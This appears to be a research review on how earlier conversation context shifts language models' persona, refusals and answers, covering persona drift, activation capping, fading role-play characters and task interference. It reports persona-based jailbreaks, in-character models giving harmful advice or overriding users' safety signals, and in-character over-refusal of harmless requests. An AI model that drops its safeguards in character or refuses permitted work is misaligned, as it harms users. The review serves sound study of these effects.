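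At that point the user asked how to obtain a fake passport. Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. Lu and colleagues take the conversation as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", in which familiar requests strengthen the pull back towards the default persona.

The return was also incomplete, because Qwen still didn't refuse in the other half of the runs even though its position had recovered. The paper gives no refusal rate for the passport question in a fresh conversation. If Qwen nearly always refuses it there, the detour's remaining effect is close to 50 percentage points. The improvement is uncertain too, because the passport question was new. A broker of insider tips may have less to offer on forged documents, so Qwen might have refused in some of the runs at any stage of the conversation.

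### A larger test after coding sessions

*ContextEcho*, the benchmark of long programming sessions, has a design much closer to a paired comparison. It copies a real session up to some point, then adds an instruction to set the coding task aside and a brief unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language is. In the control, meaningless filler of the same length replaces the session. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it keeps to the cautious manner of an AI assistant, which would normally say that it has no favourites.

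In the main comparison, all 23 models read the same session, which a Claude model had conducted. On coding-related questions, 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.23 to 1.40, while Llama 3.3 70B didn't fall (2.62 to 2.65). Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed stable, but it had little room to drop because it scored only 0.88 after filler. Among newer models tested in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and nearly zero for GPT-6.

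Announcing a change of subject is therefore not enough to restore the default manner in most of these models. This is surprising because coding was the safest domain in the drift study. Qwen 3 32B, which was tested in both studies, stayed near its default in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but its answers in *ContextEcho* showed an average gap of 0.47, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions. Differences in measurement could explain this. Lu and colleagues recorded the model's position while it was still coding, in conversations of at most 15 turns, while *ContextEcho* used questions about preferences after much longer sessions that Qwen had not written.

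The shift is also narrow. Almost no model showed a gap on factual questions, such as the capital of France, and questions about the model's name or whether it is a person produced only a small one. A change such as naming Python as a favourite language poses little safety risk. The measured size of the shift also varies by judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, five judges' average gaps across the 57 sessions ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, although the judges agreed on which models drifted more.

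The short reminder that restores the assistant manner in this benchmark overcorrects the shift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the real session, and 3.00, the maximum, with the reminder. The reminder includes the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which nearly dictate the answer that the judge rewards, so a model that follows them ends up well above its baseline.

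Unrelated messages show the effect of ordinary conversation better than the reminder does. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5, the researchers inserted four short messages that had the same form as the reminder but different content, such as converting kilometres to metres. The average score rose from 1.54 to 2.00 with unit conversions and to 1.90 with requests for headings, compared with 2.91 for the reminder. A few well-defined, routine tasks had some of the effect that Lu and colleagues saw with Qwen, without anyone mentioning the model's character.

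### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also propose a way to stop the drift, *activation capping*, which intervenes in the network whenever its activations move too far from the assistant end. The rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. (Despite the name, the cap is a floor.)

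In a made-up example, activations have only two numbers, the axis *v* is (1, 0) and the floor is 5. An activation of (3, 7) has position 3, which is 2 below the floor. The minimum in the formula is −2, and subtracting −2 times *v* gives (5, 7), which raises the position to the floor and leaves the other number unchanged. An activation of (6, 7) is above the floor, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would instead push both activations by the same amount.

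Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network. These settings cut the rate of harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly. When the team replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, the capped models suggested contacting other people and recognised the signs of a crisis.

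A 60% reduction from the unprotected rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of replies harmful. The reported result may also be slightly too favorable, since the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose the best one on the same tests. They did not report capping results for Gemma, and none of the three models was a leading commercial system or one trained to reason at length. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

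Capping may also make the model less versatile. The chosen floor is at about the level of the default assistant's average reply, so the rule presumably alters much harmless text. None of the four tests involved fiction or role-play, where users often want the model to leave its default manner. In the insider-trading conversation, capped Qwen would still play the broker, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

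Capping was also active from the start of each replayed conversation, so it prevented drift instead of reversing it. Restoring a model that has already drifted could be harder, because the strange replies it wrote would still be in its context and it might continue in the same way.

*ContextEcho* includes a small experiment of this kind. With a real coding session in the context, the researchers steered Qwen 3 32B back along Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis while it answered. Stronger steering steadily restored the model's position on the axis but not its manner, and the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. The experiment steered only one layer at a few strengths, and capping several layers might have worked better. Still, this is the second case, after the passport question, in which the axis indicated a return that the model's answers did not show.

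### Relaxation exercises for GPT-4

An earlier experiment used only text to try to bring a model back after an emotional detour. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire for humans, in which a person rates 20 statements such as "I am tense". Totals run from 20 to 80, and in humans a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety. The model answered with no extra text, after a first-person account of a traumatic experience, and after such an account followed by a relaxation exercise. There were five accounts and five exercises, each about 300 words long.

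The average score was 30.8 at baseline, 67.8 after the traumatic accounts and 44.4 after the relaxation exercises. The exercises reversed 63% of the increase, leaving the score 13.6 points above baseline. (The 25 individual scores in the paper average 45.3, not 44.4, because of an error in one of the column averages.) The results depended heavily on which texts the researchers combined.

| Traumatic account | Score after the account | After the most effective exercise | After the least effective exercise |
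|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 61.6 | 34 | 49 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 37 | 53 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 31 | 53 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 31 | 46 |
| Military trauma | 77.2 | 45 | 70 |

GPT-4 itself wrote the most effective exercise when the researchers asked for one suited to a chatbot. After two of the accounts, this exercise brought the score back almost exactly to baseline.

In a control relevant to whether small talk helps, the researchers replaced the relaxation exercise with a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual, and the score hardly fell. This fits the evidence account's prediction for neutral text, but contrasts with the effect of the practical requests, which brought Qwen's position back. The difference may be that Qwen had to answer those requests, and each helpful explanation became a new example of the assistant at work, while GPT-4 only had the manual in its prompt.

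The researchers sent each of the 20 statements as a separate prompt with the texts placed in front of it, so there was no conversation, and GPT-4 never replied to the traumatic account. They suggest testing the method in real exchanges of several turns and on other models. Their version of GPT-4 dates from late 2023, and its scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. But at least the first half of the effect, the rise in anxiety scores, is not unique to this model. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite earlier work in which six of 12 models answered anxiety questionnaires consistently, and all six scored higher after anxiety-inducing prompts than after neutral ones.

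A more basic objection is that the questionnaire may measure only the wording of the context. If a prompt contains a first-person story about an ambush and then asks for a rating of "I am tense", the obvious continuation is the narrator's answer. A relaxation exercise adds a calmer passage, and the rating falls somewhere between the two. The neutral texts can't rule out this explanation, because a vacuum cleaner manual doesn't describe a mood. Ben-Zion and colleagues themselves use "state anxiety" only as a metaphor.

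A stronger test would use a task unrelated to feelings. The same earlier work reported that anxiety-inducing prompts made models' answers more biased, which would be a real change in disposition. Ben-Zion and colleagues hoped that relaxation texts would reduce such biases, but they measured only the questionnaire score.

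## Assigned characters and what happens when the role ends

Lu and colleagues measured drift from the default persona, but many chatbots start in a character that the system prompt assigns, such as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers. If the tutor gradually reverts to the default persona and gives students the answers, that return is a failure. The baseline for these chatbots is therefore the model's behaviour in character at the start of the conversation.

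### Test questions after a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, looked for this slide in seven models from four families, ranging from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and the vain hunter Gaston. A system message described the role and told the model to stay in character, even if someone asked whether it was an AI.

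Each character then had two kinds of conversation, both more than 100 rounds long (a round is one user message and one reply). In the interviews, the user asked about the character's childhood, hobbies and values. In the task conversations, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The user's messages came from fixed lists, so odd replies from the model could not lead the user to ask odd questions.

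The researchers wanted to put hundreds of test questions to the model at various stages of a conversation. Asking them within the conversation would have changed it, and generating a new conversation for every question would have cost too much. Their solution, *dialogue conditioning*, was to generate each conversation once, cut it at ten evenly spaced points and place each resulting opening before every test question. For a 102-round conversation, the cuts come after 0, 11, 22 and 34 rounds, and so on up to 102. The model reads the system message, the opening and one question, and the researchers don't add its answer to the conversation. Comparing answers after the full conversation with answers after the empty opening gives the kind of paired comparison that defines residue, with the system prompt held fixed. The researchers also ran every model without an assigned character to see how the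 default persona behaved.

A judge model rated the characters' replies for knowledge, style and staying in character. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and fell further in the task conversations than in the interviews. On a personality test, the models' answers became less like those expected of the character and more like those of the same model with no character. By the last round, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from those of the model with no character.

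Refusals of harmful requests also moved toward the default. Models in character at first complied with more of these requests than plain models did, but as conversations grew longer, they came to refuse about as many. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, gave advice on how to kill someone painfully at the start of the conversation and refused outright after 102 rounds. Models in character also began by refusing more harmless requests than plain models did. A simple return to the default should have reduced these refusals, but in the interviews they increased. Some may have come from the character. For example, Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno, declined to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying Juno was not some Disney character's personal assistant.

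Even the longest conversation, at about 110,000 tokens (words or parts of words), was well within the length each model could read. All the models lost some of the character, though larger ones lost less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the character description.

The idea that earlier turns act as evidence about the speaker explains the task conversations well. A plain shortbread recipe is more likely to come from an ordinary assistant than from a vampire, and every recipe the model writes stays in its context. The idea explains the interviews less well. A hundred answers in Lestat's voice should make Lestat more probable, but the ratings fell there too. Either occasional slips out of character outweigh the many answers in character, or something else, such as the growing distance from the system message, also weakens the character.

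Much shorter conversations may show no fading. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) used system prompts describing a person with a certain disposition towards risk or money, and measured how much that disposition affected choices that involved neither. After seven unrelated exchanges with a shopping assistant, the effect remained in all eight models and had clearly weakened in only one.

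### Characters that held steady

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost no fading of assigned characters in newer models. They took 40 stories and scripts, stopped each one somewhere past the middle and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each play the main characters from there. At five points in every replay, the researchers interviewed the characters about their knowledge, relationships and traits, using separate copies of the context so that the interviews could not affect the story. Average scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, and the median change over a replay was zero for all six models.

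The most likely reason for the disagreement is the position of the character description. In both studies the model receives the description before every reply. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put it at the very beginning, so by the end the whole conversation stood between it and the question. The software behind *ANIMASK* builds a new prompt for every action, with the history first, then the full character card, then the character's current goal and instructions for playing the role. The card therefore stays close to the point where the model starts writing, however long the story gets.

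The replays were also shorter, with a median of 18 rounds. Dividing the reported tokens by the number of calls to the models gives an average prompt of only about 3,500 to 6,300 tokens, depending on the model. This average includes calls that ran the story world as well as those that played the characters. Everything that happened was part of the story, so nobody asked the characters for anything unrelated to it. The cards were also long and detailed.

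The scoring may also miss some fading. The *ANIMASK* judge starts from full marks and deducts points for contradicting the card, so a bland answer about a character's values can score 100, even though it would lower a rating for style. The averages also hide weak performances, since 17% to 34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the researchers' own test of whether the persona was present.

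In a control where GPT-5.5 played the stories without any cards, its trait score fell by 13 points between the first interview and the last. With cards, every model ended within five points of where it had started. This shows that the card helps keep a character stable, but not that the card's position matters. Testing that would require replaying the stories with the same card at the start of a very long prompt.

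Even a steady character may not have much influence on what the model does. Zhang and colleagues examined 2,824 decisions by characters that had passed the presence test. For each one, they replaced the card with the sentence "You are a character in this story", kept the history and had the model choose again. At about three quarters of these points, the model without the card chose a kind of action that the card would have allowed anyway. The card demonstrably changed the kind of action in fewer than one case in five. (The model had written the history with the card in place, so this figure probably understates the card's influence.)

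One character card described Isolde Varne, an aristocrat who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. Claude Sonnet 5 affirmed this priority in every interview while playing her, and scored 100 for traits. When the story reached a point where the card called for force, the model made a more cautious choice, as it also did without the card. Across all the characters, interview scores had almost no correlation with how often a character's card changed the model's decisions.

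The two studies may therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. A model can keep describing its character correctly while making many of the character's choices according to its own default dispositions, and interviews alone would not reveal this.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

In all of these conversations, the instruction to play the character stayed in force. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, David Fraile Navarro examines what happens when the character's description disappears from the context but the conversation remains. Paul was a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user on the chat service Discord. Between conversations, software sent it scheduled "heartbeat" messages telling it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user said hello. The agent replied as if Paul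 were somebody else and denied that it could send messages on Discord.

The model stopped playing Paul because of a software fault. The software supplied Paul's description when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one, so from the second turn on, the model read the entire conversation without that description. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats displaced the character, but none of 46 tests produced a failure while the description stayed in the system prompt, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word.

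He then reproduced the fault on purpose. In 40 sessions, the model received the description on the first turn only, followed by 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then the user's greeting. In 37 of them, it treated Paul as a third party, did not recognise the chat channel, or answered the user with the stock acknowledgement meant for heartbeats. None of these failures occurred in 20 sessions where the description was present on every turn. More heartbeats did not make failure more likely, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed.

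The agent sometimes stayed in the role after the description was gone. In another 20 sessions, a conversation between Paul and a person, rich in details of the character, replaced the heartbeats, and the agent never treated Paul as somebody else. Earlier turns can apparently keep a character going after the instruction that created it is gone, at least for one turn. But the heartbeats were automated and also showed almost none of Paul's personality, so either difference could explain the result.

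Putting the description back just before the greeting prevented the failure in 10 of 10 sessions. In five further conversations, the agent had already spoken of Paul as someone else. All five times, it spoke as Paul again on the turn when the description returned, even though the earlier turns were left in place.

### Sounding like Paul and answering as Claude

In the original incident, the user told the agent that he was reading its messages on Discord, and the agent immediately resumed normal conversation. Fraile Navarro repeated that correction in the 37 failed sessions, and it restored normal conversation in only 13. The most common outcome was that the agent mistook the correction for part of someone else's conversation.

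Even the agents that recovered had not necessarily become Paul again. When asked in a follow-up, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 controls that had kept the description throughout. Of the other 17 recovered agents, 13 identified themselves as Claude, and four treated "Paul" as a label or the name of the bot.

These counts come from a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after his coders disagreed. The controls typically said they were Paul, running on Opus 4.5, and the original scheme did not make clear how to code an answer containing both names. The revision changed the result little. Under the original scheme, it was 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

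An observer could easily miss the change. The greeting in the earlier tests had addressed the agent as Paul. In another variation, Fraile Navarro left the name out, and none of the ten agents without the description spoke of Paul as someone else. Their conversations looked healthy, but when he asked them directly, all ten identified themselves as Claude. This leaves some doubt about the 20 sessions in which a rich conversation seemed to preserve the character, because he introduced the direct question only in a later follow-up and nobody knows which name those agents would have given.

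Ordinary chat is a poor test of whether a model has returned to its original dispositions, because Paul and Claude would chat in much the same way. Telling them apart requires a request that they would answer differently. Similarly, a model that has finished playing a pirate may give a normal answer about a tax form, but a pirate willing to help with taxes might have given the same answer in a different accent.

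A model's name for itself is only one thing to test, and perhaps not the most important. Fraile Navarro did not test whether the agents that called themselves Claude also differed from Paul in their opinions or refusals. His study covers one model and one software set-up. After Paul's description was gone, the agents still had the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which may have told the model what it was. The agents may therefore have been following the remaining instructions, and these tests could not distinguish that from a pull towards the default persona.

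### How deeply a model adopts a character

*Personascope* (2026), by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, uses 30 tests scored by a judge model to measure a model's claimed identity and its behaviour separately. *Persona-adoption depth* is how firmly the model presents itself as the character, including when a user tries to talk it out of the role. *Value drift* is how far the character changes the model's conduct, mainly on prompts that involve harm or ethics.

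How deeply a model adopts a character can differ greatly from how much its values change. Researchers used several methods to make GPT-4.1 take on the character of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and every version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given biographical examples in its context refused, while the version given a two-sentence system prompt recommended turning the public against them. A model could also deeply adopt a harmless character, Curie, with no change in its values.

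The team found no combination of model, character and method with strong value drift and shallow adoption. If the same held after a role ended, a model that firmly called itself an assistant again would be unlikely to keep a villain's ethics. But the team took all its measurements with the character still in place, and Paul's case is a reason not to assume that a model's name and manner change together.

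In one test that comes close to ending the role explicitly, the user writes, "Please step out of any character you may have been playing", and asks who the model really is. Models that had taken on a character from examples in the context generally dropped it completely and answered as the AI. When a system prompt assigned the character, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 for depth, so it can rarely have stepped out when asked, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. The character and the wording evidently matter too, because when Lu and colleagues gave the same Llama model the role of an engineer, it answered a direct question by saying that it was a large language model but also an engineer.

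A model that refuses to step out of character may be obeying the system prompt, which outranks the user and still assigns it the role of Voldemort. The result therefore may not apply when a user starts a role-playing game in an ordinary message and then calls it off. The scores are also rough, since most combinations rest on eight samples per test, and one score fell from 0.80 to zero when the team replaced a leading question with an open one.

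### When the user says the game is over

Suppose a user has a chatbot play a cynical pirate for ten minutes, says the game is over, and then asks for its opinion of a pension plan. An experimenter could check whether the role still affects the chatbot by comparing the reply's tone, the opinion in it and the model's readiness to refuse with those in a fresh conversation. No published experiment seems to have done this for a role-play that ends with a plain announcement, although one may exist in the fast-growing literature on role-playing. In the step-out test, the experimenter only asks the model who it is.

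Some models may keep playing a role when the user wants them to stop. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had three models play the villain in a game, with a system prompt that required them to stay menacing and in character but also to respect the player's safety signals. In simulated conversations of eight turns, the two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, tended to override the signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite error and broke character. A model that keeps playing after the user calls a halt is still in the role, which is a different failure from showing traces of a role that has ended. The study did not test how the models handled an ordinary request afterwards.

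There is some evidence about a chatbot's tone after an emotional episode, but none of it involves role-play. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated users who gradually disclosed painful feelings and then returned to superficial facts about themselves. They compared the replies with those in conversations that stayed superficial throughout. Most of the initial differences were still detectable four superficial turns later, though smaller. The earlier disclosures particularly affected whether the model accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing things. Some of this may be ordinary tact towards a person who has just confided something, and playing a character such as a pirate gives no such reason for a lasting change.

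Long programming sessions had a lingering effect on most models' manner, while reckless answers inserted into the assistant's own turns rarely affected its answer to an unrelated question. By analogy, a finished role-play might affect a model's tone and professed tastes more than its willingness to do harm. This is a guess, because neither experiment tested what happens after an assigned role ends.

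A proper test would compare the role-play with a fresh conversation and with one of the same length in which the user and the model discuss pirates without anyone playing one. Without the second comparison, the subject alone could explain a change in tone. The test should end with requests that the pirate and the assistant would answer differently, and the experimenter should put each request to a separate copy of the conversation, as in dialogue conditioning. Separate copies matter most when the model is asked who is speaking. If it answers that it is an AI assistant, that answer becomes part of its context and could cause the return that the next question is supposed to measure.

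## Ordinary digressions and the model's own earlier replies

Most detours don't involve an argument or a character. A user might ask for a summary of a news story and then for help with algebra. The first request can affect how the model responds to the second, even when the user has no reason to expect it. In Jordan's experiment, one harmless question made models less willing to grant the next request.

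### Switching from one task to another

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, were the first to study such changes of task formally. They gave four models a history of exchanges on one task, usually six, followed by a question from a different task. The replies in the history were the correct answers from the datasets, so the models weren't reacting to their own mistakes. To measure a model's sensitivity to the switch, the researchers used

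τ = average of log [P(*r*\* | *u*) / P(*r*\* | *u*, *h*)]

Here *u* is the final question, *h* is the history, and *r*\* is the model's most probable reply to *u* in a fresh conversation. If the history has no effect, τ is zero. If it halves the probability of the usual reply, the logarithm is about 0.69. Like the residue, τ compares the same request with and without the earlier conversation, and it is based on the model's usual reply, whether or not that reply is correct.

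After six news summaries, all four models were less accurate on multiple-choice algebra than in a fresh conversation. The relative drop ranged from 7.6% (GPT-4) to 22.6% (Mistral 7B), although GPT-3.5's was within the margin of error. After the models classified six film reviews as positive or negative, GPT-4's accuracy on algebra fell by 9.2% but Mistral's rose by 12.2%. Switching from algebra to film reviews made little difference except to Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy fell by 5.3%. Gupta and colleagues found no good explanation for the pattern. The length of the earlier replies didn't predict the drop in accuracy, and the dissimilarity of the two tasks predicted it only weakly.

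A large τ doesn't always mean worse answers. The highest value in the algebra tests, 31.5, came from Llama when the history was also algebra questions, yet its accuracy changed by only 1.4%. τ covers the whole text of a reply, so a model that started answering with just a letter would get a high τ even if it still chose the same option.

The size of the interference also depends on the baseline. For example, Mistral's algebra accuracy was 12.2% higher after film reviews than in a fresh conversation, but it was 32.9% higher after algebra examples. Accuracy after film reviews was therefore about 16% lower than after algebra examples, even though the reviews helped. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), a later benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, compares a switched history with a history of the same task instead of with a fresh conversation. Readers need the comparison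 with a fresh conversation to tell whether a digression did any harm.

Unrelated material can also interfere when the task stays the same. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues on Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. The model answered every question correctly when each short story had its own context, but only about 75% when eight stories shared one. Summarising the older stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting them kept accuracy stable.

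### Opinions after reading and discussion

All of these models are now old, and the test questions had right answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied opinions in newer models. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again.

In the reading task, the models answered 51 survey questions about issues such as gun control and abortion, read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and answered again. In the research task, they searched the web for material themselves. In the debates, two models from different companies took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to comply with a risky request. The researchers recorded each model's stated opinion and its choice of action in a related task, where each option implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan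 restaurant would count as support for veganism.

The table gives the percentage of opinions and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: opinions | Debate: actions | Reading: opinions | Reading: actions | Research: opinions | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
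| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

When the other model used a set persuasion technique instead of debating freely, GPT-5 changed as many as 72.7% of its opinions. These figures are high partly because Geng and colleagues picked risky requests that one of the two models had accepted and the other had refused, which meant that many of the debates were about borderline cases.

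The reading results are closer to an ordinary digression, since nobody was trying to persuade the model in conversation. Some of the answers would probably have changed by chance. Chance can't explain much of the change in GPT-5's opinions, since only 1.7% of them changed after research. Its role is less clear for actions, which in most models changed about as often after research as after reading. Both activities may have had an effect, or the models' choices of action may vary a good deal from one run to the next.

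The direction of the changes is better evidence of a real effect, because reading moved the models' stated opinions towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts moved them further. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models began with mostly progressive answers and had more room to move the other way. The effect of conservative texts also tended to grow as the reading got longer, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while any change from progressive texts usually came early.

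Some of this may be reasonable, since a reader who finds a good argument ought to change their mind. To test whether the relevant arguments caused the changes, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Across three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text, and still changed 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information on a topic. But Grok also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough. And 200 sentences are a small part of a book, so the remaining text probably still made its author's politics obvious.

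### Answering before the user has finished

In the reading experiment, other people wrote the text that changed the model's answers. An ordinary conversation also contains the model's own replies, which may include guesses and mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found signs that these replies cause problems later in the conversation.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before receiving the melting rate will give three hours instead of the correct five. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 39% on average. When the same pieces came in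 a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so little of the loss came from the rewording.

In the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored lower when they attempted an answer early. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that early attempts contain wrong assumptions, which then conflict with what the user adds.

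This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the simulation's design, which ended each conversation as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If timing is measured against the actual length of the conversation, every problem solved at the first attempt counts as a late answer, because the conversation ended there. Harder problems might also lead models to guess too early.

The length of the answers also suggests that parts of earlier attempts stay in later ones. Correct programs were 27% longer when the model wrote them over several turns than when it had the full instruction from the start.

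A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to measuring residue. At the end of the conversation, the user restated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same information came in a single opening message, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. The earlier conversation lowered scores by 14 to 18 points even though the final message contained everything the model needed. The true effect may be larger, since the models in the longer conversations also had earlier chances to get the answer right.

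### Replacing the model's replies

The restatement test leaves both the user's fragments and the model's attempts in the context, so it doesn't show which of them causes the damage. Li and colleagues separated the two by replacing only the model's replies with "Acknowledged" in conversations of this kind. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by .027, from .550 to .577, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, short replacements for the model's earlier replies raised the score by .069 and length-matched ones raised it by .068, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

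Splitting the instructions had lowered these models' scores by between .137 and .224. Removing the models' own replies recovered only about a seventh of that loss on average. This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by .223 in tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by .133 in programming, perhaps because the model lost a half-finished program it could have built on. Four of the models improved overall, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149.

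Individual conversations show the same cancellation. In the tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. About a quarter of all outcomes changed, but the success rate rose by less than six percentage points.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had led to a worse result, replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the final score. On average, replacing a reply had no effect at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation, improved the result at 31.5% and made it worse at 10.8%.

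A single reply can therefore be decisive, even though replacing all of them improves results little on average, because replacing them all removes the useful replies along with the harmful ones. The selection of conversations also matters. A conversation that has already failed can't get worse, whereas the larger sample included many successes that the replacement could spoil.

Li and colleagues tested replacements at about six positions in each conversation and counted the conversation if any one of them improved the result, so the 63.7% figure is not the share of conversations ruined by one bad reply. If each replacement had an independent 15% chance of a better result just because the model was writing its later replies afresh, 62% of the conversations would have qualified. The real improvements were more common than that, and they clustered, with 100 of the 151 improved conversations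 improving at more than one position. In many cases, it seems that any of several changes could have altered the final result. Repeated runs also varied somewhat. When the researchers picked 60 of the strongest effects and ran each replacement twice more, 43 had effects in the same direction all three times.

A reply's distance from the final question had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it, so software that simply drops the oldest turns would often remove the wrong ones.

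### Omitting replies in real conversations

Laban's simulated users reveal their needs unusually slowly, and their conversations stay on one problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, which included changes of subject. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages given different parts of the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

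Leaving out the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages made answers modestly worse. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary worked better, often matching or exceeding the quality of answers with the full history. Models given their old replies in full tended to repeat them, and with summaries their new replies were about 25% shorter. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, made answers much worse.

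The old replies are often unnecessary partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. A return to the clean baseline would be most appropriate for these messages. Messages that build on an earlier answer did need that answer. For example, if a user asks the chatbot to replace the second reference in a list, it can't help much if it no longer has access to the list.

The researchers also looked for *context pollution*, in which an error or habit from an earlier reply turns up in a later one where it doesn't belong. In one example, a user had code for a data analysis method called UMAP and asked the model to switch to another, t-SNE. The model kept a setting that suited only the old code, which caused a bug. An automated judge found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. The most common kind was continuing with an earlier plan or storyline after the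 user had asked for something else.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies causes pollution, rather than the length of the context. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with Li's length test, but the experiment was almost bound to come out this way. Pollution means repeating something from an earlier reply, and a model can't carry over an old piece of code from a history that no longer contains it. A new mistake caused by the length of the context would not have counted as pollution.

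When given one of these altered histories, GPT-5.2 apologised because "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had written none of them. The model apparently treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own, which may be why it relies on that text so readily.

### Errors that the model knows about

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether a wrong answer in the context does harm only because the model mistakes it for a right one. If so, pointing out the error should undo the damage. They studied 11 models that reason at length before they answer. They placed one or two incorrect solutions in the context, told the model to check them, and had it solve the problem again. The wrong solutions came from strong open models, on problems that those models solved only some of the time.

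Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 51.9% to 17.5% with a single wrong draft. Stronger models lost much less accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems and from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 problems, while Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was unchanged for 2024 and about four points lower for 2025.

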